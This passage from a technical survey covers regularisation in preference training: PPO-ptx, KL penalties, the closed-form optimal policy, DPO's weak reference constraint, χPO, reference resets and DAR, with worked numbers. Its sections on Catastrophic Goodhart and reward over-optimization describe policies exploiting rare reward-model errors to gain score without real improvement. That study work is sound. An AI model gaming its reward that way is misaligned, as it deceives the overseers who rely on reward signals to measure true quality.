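Adding the pretraining loss also moved measures of bias and toxicity back toward GPT-3's. CrowS-Pairs presents two sentences that differ in the social group they mention, and OpenAI measured how evenly a model divided its probability between them. The score is an entropy in bits, where higher counts as less biased and 1 means no preference. At 175B, it was 0.410 for GPT-3, 0.326 for PPO and 0.413 for PPO-ptx, so the return to GPT-3's behaviour was an improvement. On a test of toxic language, where lower is better, the 1.3B scores were 0.228 for GPT-3, 0.213 for PPO and 0.228 for PPO-ptx, so the return undid PPO's improvement.

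These two results come from prompts with no instruction. When the prompt asked for polite and unbiased text, PPO-ptx did not return to GPT-3's level on either test. Its CrowS-Pairs score was 0.243, compared with 0.362 for GPT-3, and its toxicity at 1.3B was 0.179, compared with 0.211. Here too, the pretraining text seems to have influenced the model most when prompts looked like ordinary documents, although truthfulness at 1.3B fell with or without an instruction.

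Ouyang and colleagues warned that mixing in pretraining data could make undesirable behaviour more likely when the data contain it. They suggested filtering toxic passages out of the mix or adding synthetic instructions to it. Because the mix is a small sample, a developer could filter it far more strictly than a whole pretraining corpus. But a heavily filtered sample no longer represents everything the model learned, so it would not protect abilities tied to the missing text.

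### When a KL penalty was enough

Alibaba's experience with its first Qwen models was different. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes PPO training with a KL coefficient of 0.04 and an added pretraining gradient. With the reward model used, the KL penalty alone was enough to counteract the alignment tax on tests of common sense and reading comprehension, but not on code and mathematics.

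Reading comprehension is where OpenAI's KL penalty had failed. The strength of the penalty is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since OpenAI had tried much larger coefficients. A difference in pretraining might explain it, because Alibaba had included instruction data in Qwen's pretraining, and preference training may therefore have had to change Qwen less than GPT-3. The reward models, prompts and benchmarks also differed. Bai and colleagues at Alibaba report their finding without the scores behind it, so it is hard to judge how much performance the model still lost with the penalty.

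The two teams largely agree on how to use the pretraining gradient. The Qwen team found that the method needed far more pretraining data than PPO data to be effective. Too large a coefficient interfered with learning from the reward, and too small a one barely reduced the alignment tax.

*InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes how Shanghai AI Laboratory followed InstructGPT in adding a pretraining loss to PPO, but with only about half as much pretraining data as PPO data. Relative to the reinforcement learning data, that is roughly a sixteenth of what OpenAI used, if both teams counted in the same way. OpenAI had seen the pretraining loss creep upwards with a ratio of four, so a ratio of one half might provide only a weak anchor. InternLM2 used a KL coefficient of 0.01 and a pretraining loss coefficient of 0.5. The latter is hard to compare with OpenAI's 27.8, because the right value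 depends on the scale of the reward and on whether the code sums or averages the loss over tokens.

Anthropic's 13B and 52B models of 2022 avoided most of the tax without any pretraining text, but with different base models and preference data.

### Substitutes for pretraining text

A next-token loss can use any text, and several methods similar to PPO-ptx use text other than pretraining data. The choice of text matters because the loss directly protects only what that text contains.

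*ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) attributes "capability forgetting" to the difference between the data used in SFT and in reinforcement learning, which bring out different abilities. To counter it, the paper adds a next-token loss on a small amount of SFT data, made up of human-annotated prompts and responses, to each reinforcement learning step. As in PPO-ptx, this loss supplements the KL penalty.

Developers have already checked SFT data for quality, and fine-tuners without access to the pretraining corpus can still use them. SFT data are also formatted as conversations, so they may protect zero-shot answers better than web text does. But they don't directly protect abilities that the model learned in pretraining and that no SFT example uses. If SFT has already weakened an ability, as it seems to have done with zero-shot performance on DROP, training on more of the same data could keep it weak.

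In DPO, the usual addition is a negative log-likelihood (NLL) loss on the preferred response. Lambert gives the combined loss as

L = L_DPO − α log π(y_w | x) / |y_w|

where y_w is the preferred response, |y_w| is its length in tokens and α sets the strength of the new term. The term counters DPO's tendency to make both responses less likely.

Suppose a preferred and a rejected response each have 50 tokens and a log-probability of −20 under the reference policy, with DPO's β set to 0.1 and α to 1. Training could lower the preferred response to −25 and the rejected one to −35, or it could leave the preferred response at −20 and lower the rejected one to −30. The gap is 10 nats either way, so the DPO loss is 0.31 in both cases. The per-token NLL term is 0.5 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, so the combined loss favours keeping the preferred response likely. The first outcome still reduces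 the combined loss from its starting value of 1.09 to 0.81, so the NLL term does not rule it out.

The NLL term keeps good answers probable, but those answers come from the same preference data that cause the drift. If the data contain no translation, the term doesn't penalize the model for getting worse at translation. It is closer to a small amount of extra SFT than to replay of pretraining data.

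*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) combines SFT and reinforcement learning for a different reason. At each step, the researchers start from one copy of the weights and run separate batches of reinforcement learning and SFT in parallel. In their experiments, SFT alone usually reduced general abilities, while reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model had the least effect on them. They therefore use reinforcement learning as the anchor, keeping the model near its original distribution while the SFT data teach reasoning it would seldom produce. PPO-ptx does the reverse, using the next-token loss to limit the damage from reinforcement learning. The difference in the text probably matters, because SFT examples can pull a model toward a new style, whereas GPT-3's pretraining passages came from the distribution it had already learned.

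### Pretraining text in recent models

Clear examples of pretraining text in reinforcement learning are hard to find in model reports from 2025 and 2026. The nearest is Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an auxiliary "PTX loss" and credits the idea to earlier work, but the loss uses hand-selected, high-quality samples that the report does not describe as pretraining text. Moonshot wanted to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the limited range of reinforcement learning tasks. It reports that the loss substantially improved generalization but gives no figures for a run without it.

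The pretraining loss may have mattered more in Kimi K2 than in InstructGPT. Kimi K2's objective also penalises changes in log-probability, but like PPO's clip it measures them from the policy that generated the latest responses. The hand-selected samples are therefore the only part of the described objective that stays fixed as the policy changes.

Moonshot's next report, *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), describes a revised reinforcement learning objective with a new clipping rule and a penalty for distance from the previous policy, but no PTX term. Moonshot may have dropped the loss or left it out of the description. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their current training objectives to show whether they use a PTX loss.

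Kimi's apparent change would fit a pattern Lambert describes, in which developers add a regularizer to stabilise one model and leave it out of the next. He writes that, as of 2026, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback use a KL penalty against a reference policy.

Convenience is probably part of the reason. PPO-ptx needs a sample of the pretraining corpus, which developers working from someone else's model usually do not have, and it doubled OpenAI's training time. Weight averaging needs no pretraining text and almost no extra training. A KL penalty needs only a frozen copy of an earlier model and one more pass over each response.

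## Penalising distance from a reference policy

According to *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), the KL penalty is meant to preserve the reference policy's knowledge and limit the exploitation of errors in the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, gives a third purpose, which is to keep answers varied. How well the penalty achieves these aims depends on which policy maximises the penalised objective, and a short derivation gives that policy exactly.

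### The objective, response by response and token by token

For prompts x from a training set D, the method maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β E[ KL( π(·|x) || π_ref(·|x) ) ]

The first average is over prompts and the policy's own responses, and the second is over prompts alone. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of divergence.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the penalty splits into one term per token:

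β ( log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) )

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which this penalty applies at every token and the policy receives the reward model's score at the end of the response. A token with probability 0.6 under the policy and 0.3 under the reference incurs a penalty of 0.69β. The penalty is negative when the policy samples a token to which it assigns a lower probability than the reference does, but its expected value under the policy is never negative.

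Because the penalty is summed over tokens, it depends on how much text changes and not on how much the change matters. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) points out that changing how a reasoning model writes an attempt at a problem adds a penalty roughly proportional to the attempt's length, often hundreds of tokens, while changing its decision about what to do next adds only one token's penalty. Refusals show the same imbalance. Suppose a reference policy opens its answer with a refusal 1 per cent of the time and training raises this to 90 per cent. The penalty is 3.8 nats if the rest of each answer follows as the reference would have continued it. A slight change of wording that averages 0.05 nats a token over 400 tokens adds 20 nats.

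OpenAI subtracted the penalty from the reward, but many later systems add an estimate of it directly to the training loss. One example is GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each response relative to other responses to the same prompt. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that nobody had systematically studied how the choice of estimator affects the trained model.

### The policy that the penalty aims at

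For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Writing r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) puts both parts under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The quantity in square brackets is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one over all responses. Let Z be its sum, and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

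The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*)

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimal policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar proof. Under π*, each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

Take a prompt with three possible responses:

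| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.003 |
| B | 0.29 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. At β = 0.2 they are 1, 148 and about 22,000, enough to make the rarest response the most common. The average reward rises from 0.31 under the reference to 0.60 at β = 1, with a divergence of 0.15 nats, and to 1.83 at β = 0.2, with a divergence of 3.58 nats. Always answering C would get the full 2 points, but with a divergence of 4.6 nats. At β = 0.2 its objective would be 1.08, slightly below the optimum of 1.12.

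The coefficients used in practice are often much smaller. At OpenAI's β of 0.02, a lead of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds by 148, and a lead of 1 multiplies them by about 5 × 10²¹. The optimum for such a small β can be very far from the reference. If the trained policy is still close, that is partly because training ended before it reached the optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL. A developer who wants more movement can lower β or replace the reference with a newer policy. Replacing the reference worked better in the experiments of *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

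### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the reward gives the likelihood exp(r/β), and π* is the posterior.

Adding a constant to every reward leaves π* unchanged, so the rewards in the example above could just as well be −2, −1 and 0. At β = 1 their exponentials are 0.14, 0.37 and 1, which can serve as the probabilities that a filter accepts A, B and C. If responses are sampled from the reference and passed through this filter, the accepted ones are A, B and C in the proportions 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, which is exactly the optimum in the table. The filter rejects 79 per cent of samples at β = 1 and almost 99 per cent at β = 0.2. Reinforcement learning trains the model to produce the filtered distribution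 directly.

Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to explain why the penalty is needed. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and training explores every possible response. They argue that training with the penalty works because it fits a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Maximising reward alone leads to this collapse, while Generative Distributional Control, which fits a target distribution but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results.

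The reading also separates two ways fine-tuning can fail. The target may be wrong because the reward misrepresents what people want, or training may fail to reach a good target. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the reading gives little guidance on settings such as β and does not yet explain the square-root relation between reward and KL that Bai and colleagues observed at Anthropic. The likelihood also includes the reward model's errors, and at β = 0.2, overrating a response by one point multiplies its weight by 148.

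### What the optimum keeps

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ] × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

If two responses earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps their relative odds the same as under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem by algebra three times as often as by geometry, and a checking program gives every correct solution one point. The optimal policy still produces correct algebraic solutions three times as often as correct geometric ones, whatever the value of β. A learned reward model, however, seldom gives two responses exactly the same score, and at β = 0.02 a difference of 0.05 multiplies the odds by about 12.

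The optimal policy also gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, describes this as reweighting what the base model already supports. Language models ordinarily give every token at least a tiny probability, so in practice it matters more how much the probability of a rare response can grow. If all rewards lie between −B and B, Kang bounds this growth by a factor of exp(2B/β). With B = 1 and β = 0.2, a one-in-a-million response could reach a probability of about 2 per cent.

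Under this formula, a response that scores poorly can lose almost all of its probability. Response A in the table fell from 70 per cent to 0.3 per cent. If A was the accurate answer and the reward model gave a higher score to a more confident one, the penalty only slowed the fall in A's probability.

### An ability that no training prompt uses

Suppose that every prompt in reinforcement learning is an English request and that none involves French. A policy could match the reference exactly on all of these prompts but respond to any request to translate French with nonsense. Its penalty would be zero, because the penalty is averaged over only the training prompts, and its reward would equal the reference's. The two policies would therefore score equally on the objective for any value of β. Switching to forward KL would not change this, because it would average over the same prompts.

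The usual argument for the penalty assumes that a policy close to the reference on the training prompts is also close to it on the prompts where an ability is used. The argument needs this assumption to conclude that the policy can translate French because the reference can. The imagined policy is a counterexample to the assumption.

If a policy could choose its responses to each prompt independently, nothing would preserve its French. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove for a related objective that the problem then splits into a separate problem for each prompt. But they add that a real language model can't choose its responses independently, since the same parameters shape its responses to many prompts. This is the best reply to the French case, because if English answers and French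 translation depend on many of the same parameters, keeping the English answers stable should also preserve some of the French.

How much it holds depends on the direction in which the weights move. For a small change Δ in the weights,

KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly each direction changes the responses to the training prompts. A direction that leaves all the English answers alone costs nothing, but it earns nothing either, so the objective doesn't push the weights along it. The more realistic danger is a direction that changes English a little and French a great deal. Say an update raises the reward by 0.3, moves the English responses by 2 nats and ruins French translation. At β = 0.02 the penalty is 0.04, so the update improves the objective by 0.26. A β above 0.15 would make the update unprofitable, but only by giving up the reward along with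 it.

Experiments suggest that shared weights provide partial protection at best. OpenAI's largest PPO model got worse at French-to-English translation despite its KL penalty, and raising the penalty in a smaller model did not restore other lost abilities. Alibaba's penalty protected some of Qwen's abilities but not all. None of these experiments isolates the French case, because a few of OpenAI's prompts were not in English and the penalty let the policy move somewhat from the reference.

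### When the reward has heavy-tailed errors

The penalty can also fail on the training prompts. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward U as the true utility V plus an error X, and ask whether a small KL divergence guarantees that a high U means a high V. The answer depends on how often extreme errors occur under the reference policy.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance that a response from the reference policy scores above t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises its average reward by about 1.5 with a divergence of only 0.013 nats. If it instead produces scores above a million once in a million responses, the average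 rises by the same amount with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. A policy can reach any average reward with as little divergence as desired by producing high enough scores rarely enough.

This trick stops working when the tail is light. Suppose the chance of a score above t under the reference policy is e^(−t). Making scores above 1,000 occur once in a thousand responses then raises the average score by about 1 point and adds about 1 nat of KL divergence. Choosing a higher threshold does not reduce the divergence needed per point gained.

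Kwa and colleagues prove the general result for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average. If the true utility is light-tailed, any gain in average utility over the reference policy vanishes as the KL divergence approaches zero. A policy can therefore have enormous learned reward and almost no KL divergence, with no real improvement in true utility. Heavy tails also invalidate the derivation of π*, because the sum Z is infinite for every β and the penalised objective has no optimum.

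The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together, so true utility could also rise. They are more worried about training with a cap on KL, because once the average reward is high, a policy can stay under the cap by giving up ordinary quality and making its rare exploits more extreme.

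They also prove that if error and utility are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty increases the optimum's true utility without bound. This can fail if error and utility are not independent. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only responses of middling quality have any error. The highest scores then go to middling responses with errors that happen to raise their scores, and selecting for still higher scores stops improving quality.

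To see which case applies in practice, the team examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The scores looked light-tailed on most samples, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The team also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but a policy that used the best one 1 per cent of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward while moving 13 nats from Llama 2 Chat. The search covered a tiny part of the space of possible sequences, and light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence about the error they contain.

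A bounded reward, such as the 0 or 1 awarded by a checking program, rules out this particular failure. Clipping an unbounded reward also does so, but can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would lose its incentive to seek unusually large gains or avoid unusually large losses. Reward over-optimization also occurs with light-tailed reward models. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to reward errors that depend on quality, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why preference training works as well as it does.

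### The reference policy inside DPO

DPO has no separate penalty term, but the reference enters through the formula for π*. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the unknown Z(x) cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy being trained in place of π* and obtain the loss

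−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Predicting a preference with 88 per cent confidence requires a gap of 20 nats between the two log-ratios at β = 0.1, but only 4 nats at β = 0.5. In this sense, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

DPO ties the policy to the reference only through the two responses in each pair. Suppose a reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the data contain only comparisons of A with B. One trained policy gives them 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10, and another gives them 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90. A is four times as likely as B under both, so their DPO losses are identical. Yet the reverse KL from the reference is 0.17 nats for the first policy and 1.78 for the second. PPO would sample C from the second policy and penalise its increased probability, while DPO doesn't sample from the policy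 during training.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that this is a general property. The same DPO loss can be derived with a penalty that covers every possible response or one that covers only the responses in the data. Under the narrower penalty, if some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as those in it, the optimal policy gives each response in the data at most 37 per cent of its reference probability. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, show that DPO can even produce a policy with infinite reverse KL when the reference doesn't cover all the responses the policy might give.

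*Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that, in practice, probability moves steadily away from both the preferred and rejected responses during training. This is not always harmful. Song and colleagues argue that when the data contain only mediocre responses, a model that generalises well should move probability to better responses outside the data. But the loss has no term that checks whether the responses that gain probability are better. A weak constraint also does not always lead to a lot of forgetting, since DPO reduced capability scores much less than SFT did in *CapTrack*'s tests.

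Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, attribute part of the problem to KL itself. Their method, χPO, adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty grows with the probability ratio π/π_ref instead of its logarithm, so for a response the policy has made 100 times as likely, the KL term is about 4.6 and the chi-squared term is 100. With rewards between 0 and R, a response's probability can grow by a factor of up to about exp(R/β) under a KL penalty and about 1 + R/β under the combined penalty. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

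They illustrate the difference with four possible responses, two of them rare. With ten comparisons sampled from the reference below, there is a 12 per cent chance that neither rare response appears. The data then cannot show which of the two is good, and training may settle on the wrong one. This is the outcome at β = 0.1:

| Response | Reference | True reward | Learned reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
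| Common | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Rare and good | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | below 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Rare and bad | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Other | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | below 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Average true reward | 0.30 | | | 0.03 | 0.36 |

DPO puts nearly all its probability on a response that no one has rated, while χPO moves most of its probability to the common response, for which there is evidence. PPO with the same learned reward and β would have the same optimum as DPO, so sampling from the policy would not help here.

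Huang and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o judging its summaries against a baseline. After one pass through the data at β = 0.05, the two methods were about equal, with win rates of 56.5 per cent for χPO and 55.8 per cent for DPO. After four passes, χPO had fallen to 48.0 per cent and DPO to 38.0. At β = 0.005, DPO won only 14.7 per cent after one pass and 0.5 per cent after four, while χPO stayed above 50 per cent. The χPO policy also stayed much closer to the reference at the same β, as expected, because χPO adds a second penalty of the same strength. The near-tie at DPO's standard setting suggests that χPO mainly limits the damage from bad settings and long training, and does less to improve the best result.

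Song and colleagues fix a different problem with DPO. Their method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the preference pairs and adds a reverse-KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy, which need no human labels. On the same summarisation task, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO and ended closer to the reference policy. The added penalty can apply to a response that appears nowhere in the preference data, but only if the policy generates that response for one of the training prompts.

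## Which model to use as the reference, and whether to keep one

A penalty for distance from a reference policy discourages changes to anything the reference does, including its faults. The policy that maximises the penalised objective depends directly on the choice of reference, although OpenAI found that InstructGPT's regressions remained whether the reference was GPT-3 or an SFT model.

### Pretrained model, SFT model or recent checkpoint

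Suppose a pretrained model answers a reading question with a bare phrase half the time, and SFT cuts that to 5 per cent. If the reward model scores both forms of answer equally, the optimal policy keeps the reference's odds between them. It gives bare phrases half the time if the reference is the pretrained model, but only 5 per cent of the time if the reference is the SFT model. A penalty toward the SFT model therefore preserves any damage SFT did.

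A pretrained reference has the opposite drawback, because anchoring to it also penalises changes that developers want. If the pretrained model answers an instruction only 10 per cent of the time, a policy that always answers is at least 2.3 nats away from it. If the reference is instead an SFT model that answers 95 per cent of the time, the minimum is 0.05 nats.

If the reference is a recent checkpoint, the penalty covers only changes made since that checkpoint. It doesn't help restore abilities lost earlier, and if the developer keeps replacing the checkpoint, nothing limits the total drift.

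### How small steps add up

PPO's clip compares the policy with the most recent checkpoint, the one that generated the latest batch. If a token starts with a probability of 1 per cent and always has a positive advantage, and each batch raises its probability by 20 per cent, the most that the clip rewards, the drift grows as follows. The divergences are in nats and cover only the choice between this token and all others.

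| Batches | Probability of token | KL from previous policy | KL from starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.0004 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.001 | 0.062 |
| 15 | 0.154 | 0.003 | 0.288 |
| 20 | 0.383 | 0.009 | 1.106 |

Each of the twenty steps moves the policy by at most 0.01 nats, and the steps sum to about 0.04 nats, but the policy ends 1.1 nats from where it started. InstructGPT's training had 500 batches.

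A penalty for moving away from the starting policy would stop this climb. If the token adds 0.1 to the reward and the penalty coefficient β is 0.05, the token's odds at the optimum are about 7.4 times their starting value, and its probability settles at 7 per cent.

Trust-region methods limit how far each step moves the policy. They keep training stable, since an update based on the previous policy's responses becomes unreliable if the new policy moves too far from the previous one. They can still affect what a model forgets, because they change the path training takes.

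### A step limit for supervised fine-tuning

Ordinary SFT has no trust region. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, added one by treating every token in the training data as having an advantage of 1 and applying PPO's clip. Their method, PSFT, maximises

min( ρ, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) )

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under a saved copy of the policy. They set ε to 0.28. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 28 per cent, it contributes no gradient until the training program replaces the saved copy, which happens every few updates.

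The team trained two instruction-tuned models on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. They tested them on six mathematics benchmarks and seven out-of-domain benchmarks, including IFEval, the test of instruction following:

| Model | Training | Mathematics | Out-of-domain average | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 38.0 | 59.9 | 73.9 |
| | SFT | 48.0 | 57.9 | 54.4 |
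| | SFT with KL penalty | 47.1 | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| | PSFT | 47.0 | 61.3 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 20.1 | 52.7 | 78.1 |
| | SFT | 36.8 | 50.5 | 33.5 |
| | SFT with KL penalty | 34.5 | 49.3 | 34.2 |
| | PSFT | 35.9 | 59.3 | 69.8 |

PSFT scored about one point lower than SFT in mathematics but kept most of the instruction following that SFT lost. IFEval accounts for about four fifths of PSFT's out-of-domain lead over SFT on Qwen and three fifths on Llama. Without IFEval, the lead is 0.8 points on Qwen and 4.2 on Llama, and SFT scores higher than the untrained models. The KL penalty helped little, but the comparison used only one coefficient, and a different one might have done better.

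The researchers also tried never replacing the saved copy, so the initial Qwen model served as a fixed reference. Its IFEval score rose to 76.5, but its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose only from 11.3 before training to 13.0. Replacing the copy every four updates gave 22.5 on AIME and 72.1 on IFEval, which suggests that the fixed reference prevented forgetting largely by limiting how much the model learned.

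The moving limit cannot restore what earlier training has removed. Another variant began with ordinary SFT before switching to PSFT. It had the highest mathematics scores of any method, but its IFEval score fell to 55.1 on Qwen and 33.1 on Llama, about the same as with SFT alone.

In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen3-4B on preferred responses from a preference dataset and report a lower alignment tax with PSFT. PSFT kept more general ability than SFT but also learned less. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of chat responses, was 11.4 per cent, against 17.9 for SFT. Doubling the number of PSFT steps raised this to 17.4 per cent, and the model still retained its general abilities relatively well. The longer run is better evidence for the method than the shorter one because its progress on the target task was similar to SFT's. DPO then raised the win rate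 to 30.2 per cent for the longer PSFT run and 26.5 for the SFT model. The shorter PSFT run gained most, reaching 36.4 per cent.

### Resetting the reference

A reference reset is a compromise between a fixed reference and a step limit. The reference stays fixed for many updates, and then the current policy replaces it. In the example above, the token's probability settled at 7 per cent. After a reset, 7 per cent becomes the starting point for the penalty, and the probability settles at 36 per cent. After a second reset, it settles at 80 per cent.

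The method came into use for long reasoning runs with ProRL (2025). *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related run at NVIDIA, which used about 16,000 GPU-hours to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following. As training went on, the KL term could dominate the loss and shrink the updates. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the team reset the reference and the optimizer's running averages of past gradients.

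The clearest example came at the end of the first stage, when the score on programming problems dropped sharply. The team reset the reference model and the optimizer but kept the other settings, and validation scores improved again. Most later resets coincided with other changes, such as new data or longer responses. Because every reset also cleared the optimizer, it's unclear how much the new reference contributed. The final model improved in all five domains, but it had trained on all five, so these gains are weak evidence about forgetting.

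It is also unclear whether the KL term held training back. β was 0.0001, so 100 nats of divergence would subtract only 0.01 from the objective. If the penalty was the obstacle, reducing it should work as well as resetting the reference, because in theory the optimum after i periods of training with resets is the same as the optimum with the original reference and a penalty coefficient of β/i.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers tried weaker penalties from the start and a penalty that fell when the reward stopped rising. Neither matched resets. The table gives the percentage of summaries that a separate reward model, standing in for true quality, preferred to a reference summary:

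| Model | GRPO with fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5 | 82.0 |

The researchers attribute the difference to the path training takes. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradients were large. Once the reward levelled off, further training shrank the gradients and moved the policy to a flatter region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward. The reward model also became more accurate on the policy's responses there, so the next period began with more reliable rewards. The researchers therefore reset after a fixed number of updates rather than as soon as the reward stopped rising. A falling penalty has the same optimum in theory but doesn't repeat this cycle.

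The measurements fit this account, but they show only a correlation between flatness and accuracy. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens. Resets did not consistently help DPO, and the researchers suggest this is because DPO has no reward model to exploit.

Resets did less well on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. With a fixed reference, the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B Qwen models won 16.9, 27.6 and 52.8 per cent of comparisons, against 17.4, 27.1 and 49.2 per cent with resets. These runs of 500 to 1,000 updates may have been too short, because the method needs many more updates than ordinary training. Penalising large gradients directly, with no KL penalty, worked better than either at every size, winning 18.5, 29.2 and 59.2 per cent.

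### Blending the initial and current policies

A reset replaces the old reference completely. DAR, the method introduced in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, keeps the initial policy π_0 in the penalty alongside the current policy π_t:

β [ α KL(π || π_0) + (1 − α) KL(π || π_t) ]

This equals β times the KL divergence from a single blended reference, proportional to π_0^α π_t^(1−α), plus a term that doesn't depend on π. With α = 0.1, if a token's probability has risen from 1 per cent under π_0 to 50 per cent under π_t, the blend gives it 39 per cent. Setting α to 1 gives an ordinary fixed reference, and setting it to 0 limits only the change at each step.

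The blend does limit total drift, though weakly. If the scores stayed fixed and training continued until the policy stopped changing, π and π_t would be equal, and the formula for the optimum would reduce to

π(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp( r(y) / αβ )

This is the optimum under a fixed penalty, with coefficient αβ, for moving away from the initial policy. At α = 0.1, the long-run penalty coefficient is therefore a tenth of β.

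DAR trains the policy on its own responses with a next-token loss, giving each response a weight of

(π_0/π_t)^α × exp(A/β)

Responses that were more likely under the initial policy get more weight, as do those with a higher advantage A. A cap keeps any one response from dominating.

In the main experiment, Qwen2-7B learned from scores given by a larger Qwen model, and GPT-4-Turbo compared its responses with those of the starting model. DAR won an average of 92.4 per cent of comparisons across summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, while GRPO won 85.2 per cent and PPO 78.8. Most of DAR's lead over GRPO came from summarisation, where DAR won 98.3 per cent and GRPO 83.0. The two were almost level on harmlessness, at 85.8 and 85.5 per cent.

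DAR changes both the reference and the training loss, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the reference. A separate test on helpfulness comes closer to isolating it. Adding the second KL term to PPO, while keeping PPO's clip, raised the win rate from 80.9 to 90.4 per cent.

The initial policy still mattered. Lowering α improved measured performance and made responses longer, but at α = 0 the responses became needlessly long, and 8 per cent never reached an end marker.

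The researchers also report that DAR achieves more reward for a given amount of KL than competing methods. But for DAR they plot the blended KL, which at a low α mostly measures distance from the current policy, so the plot doesn't show that DAR stays closer to the initial model. The win rates also don't show how well the model kept abilities outside the three tasks.

### Removing the reference when a program checks the answers

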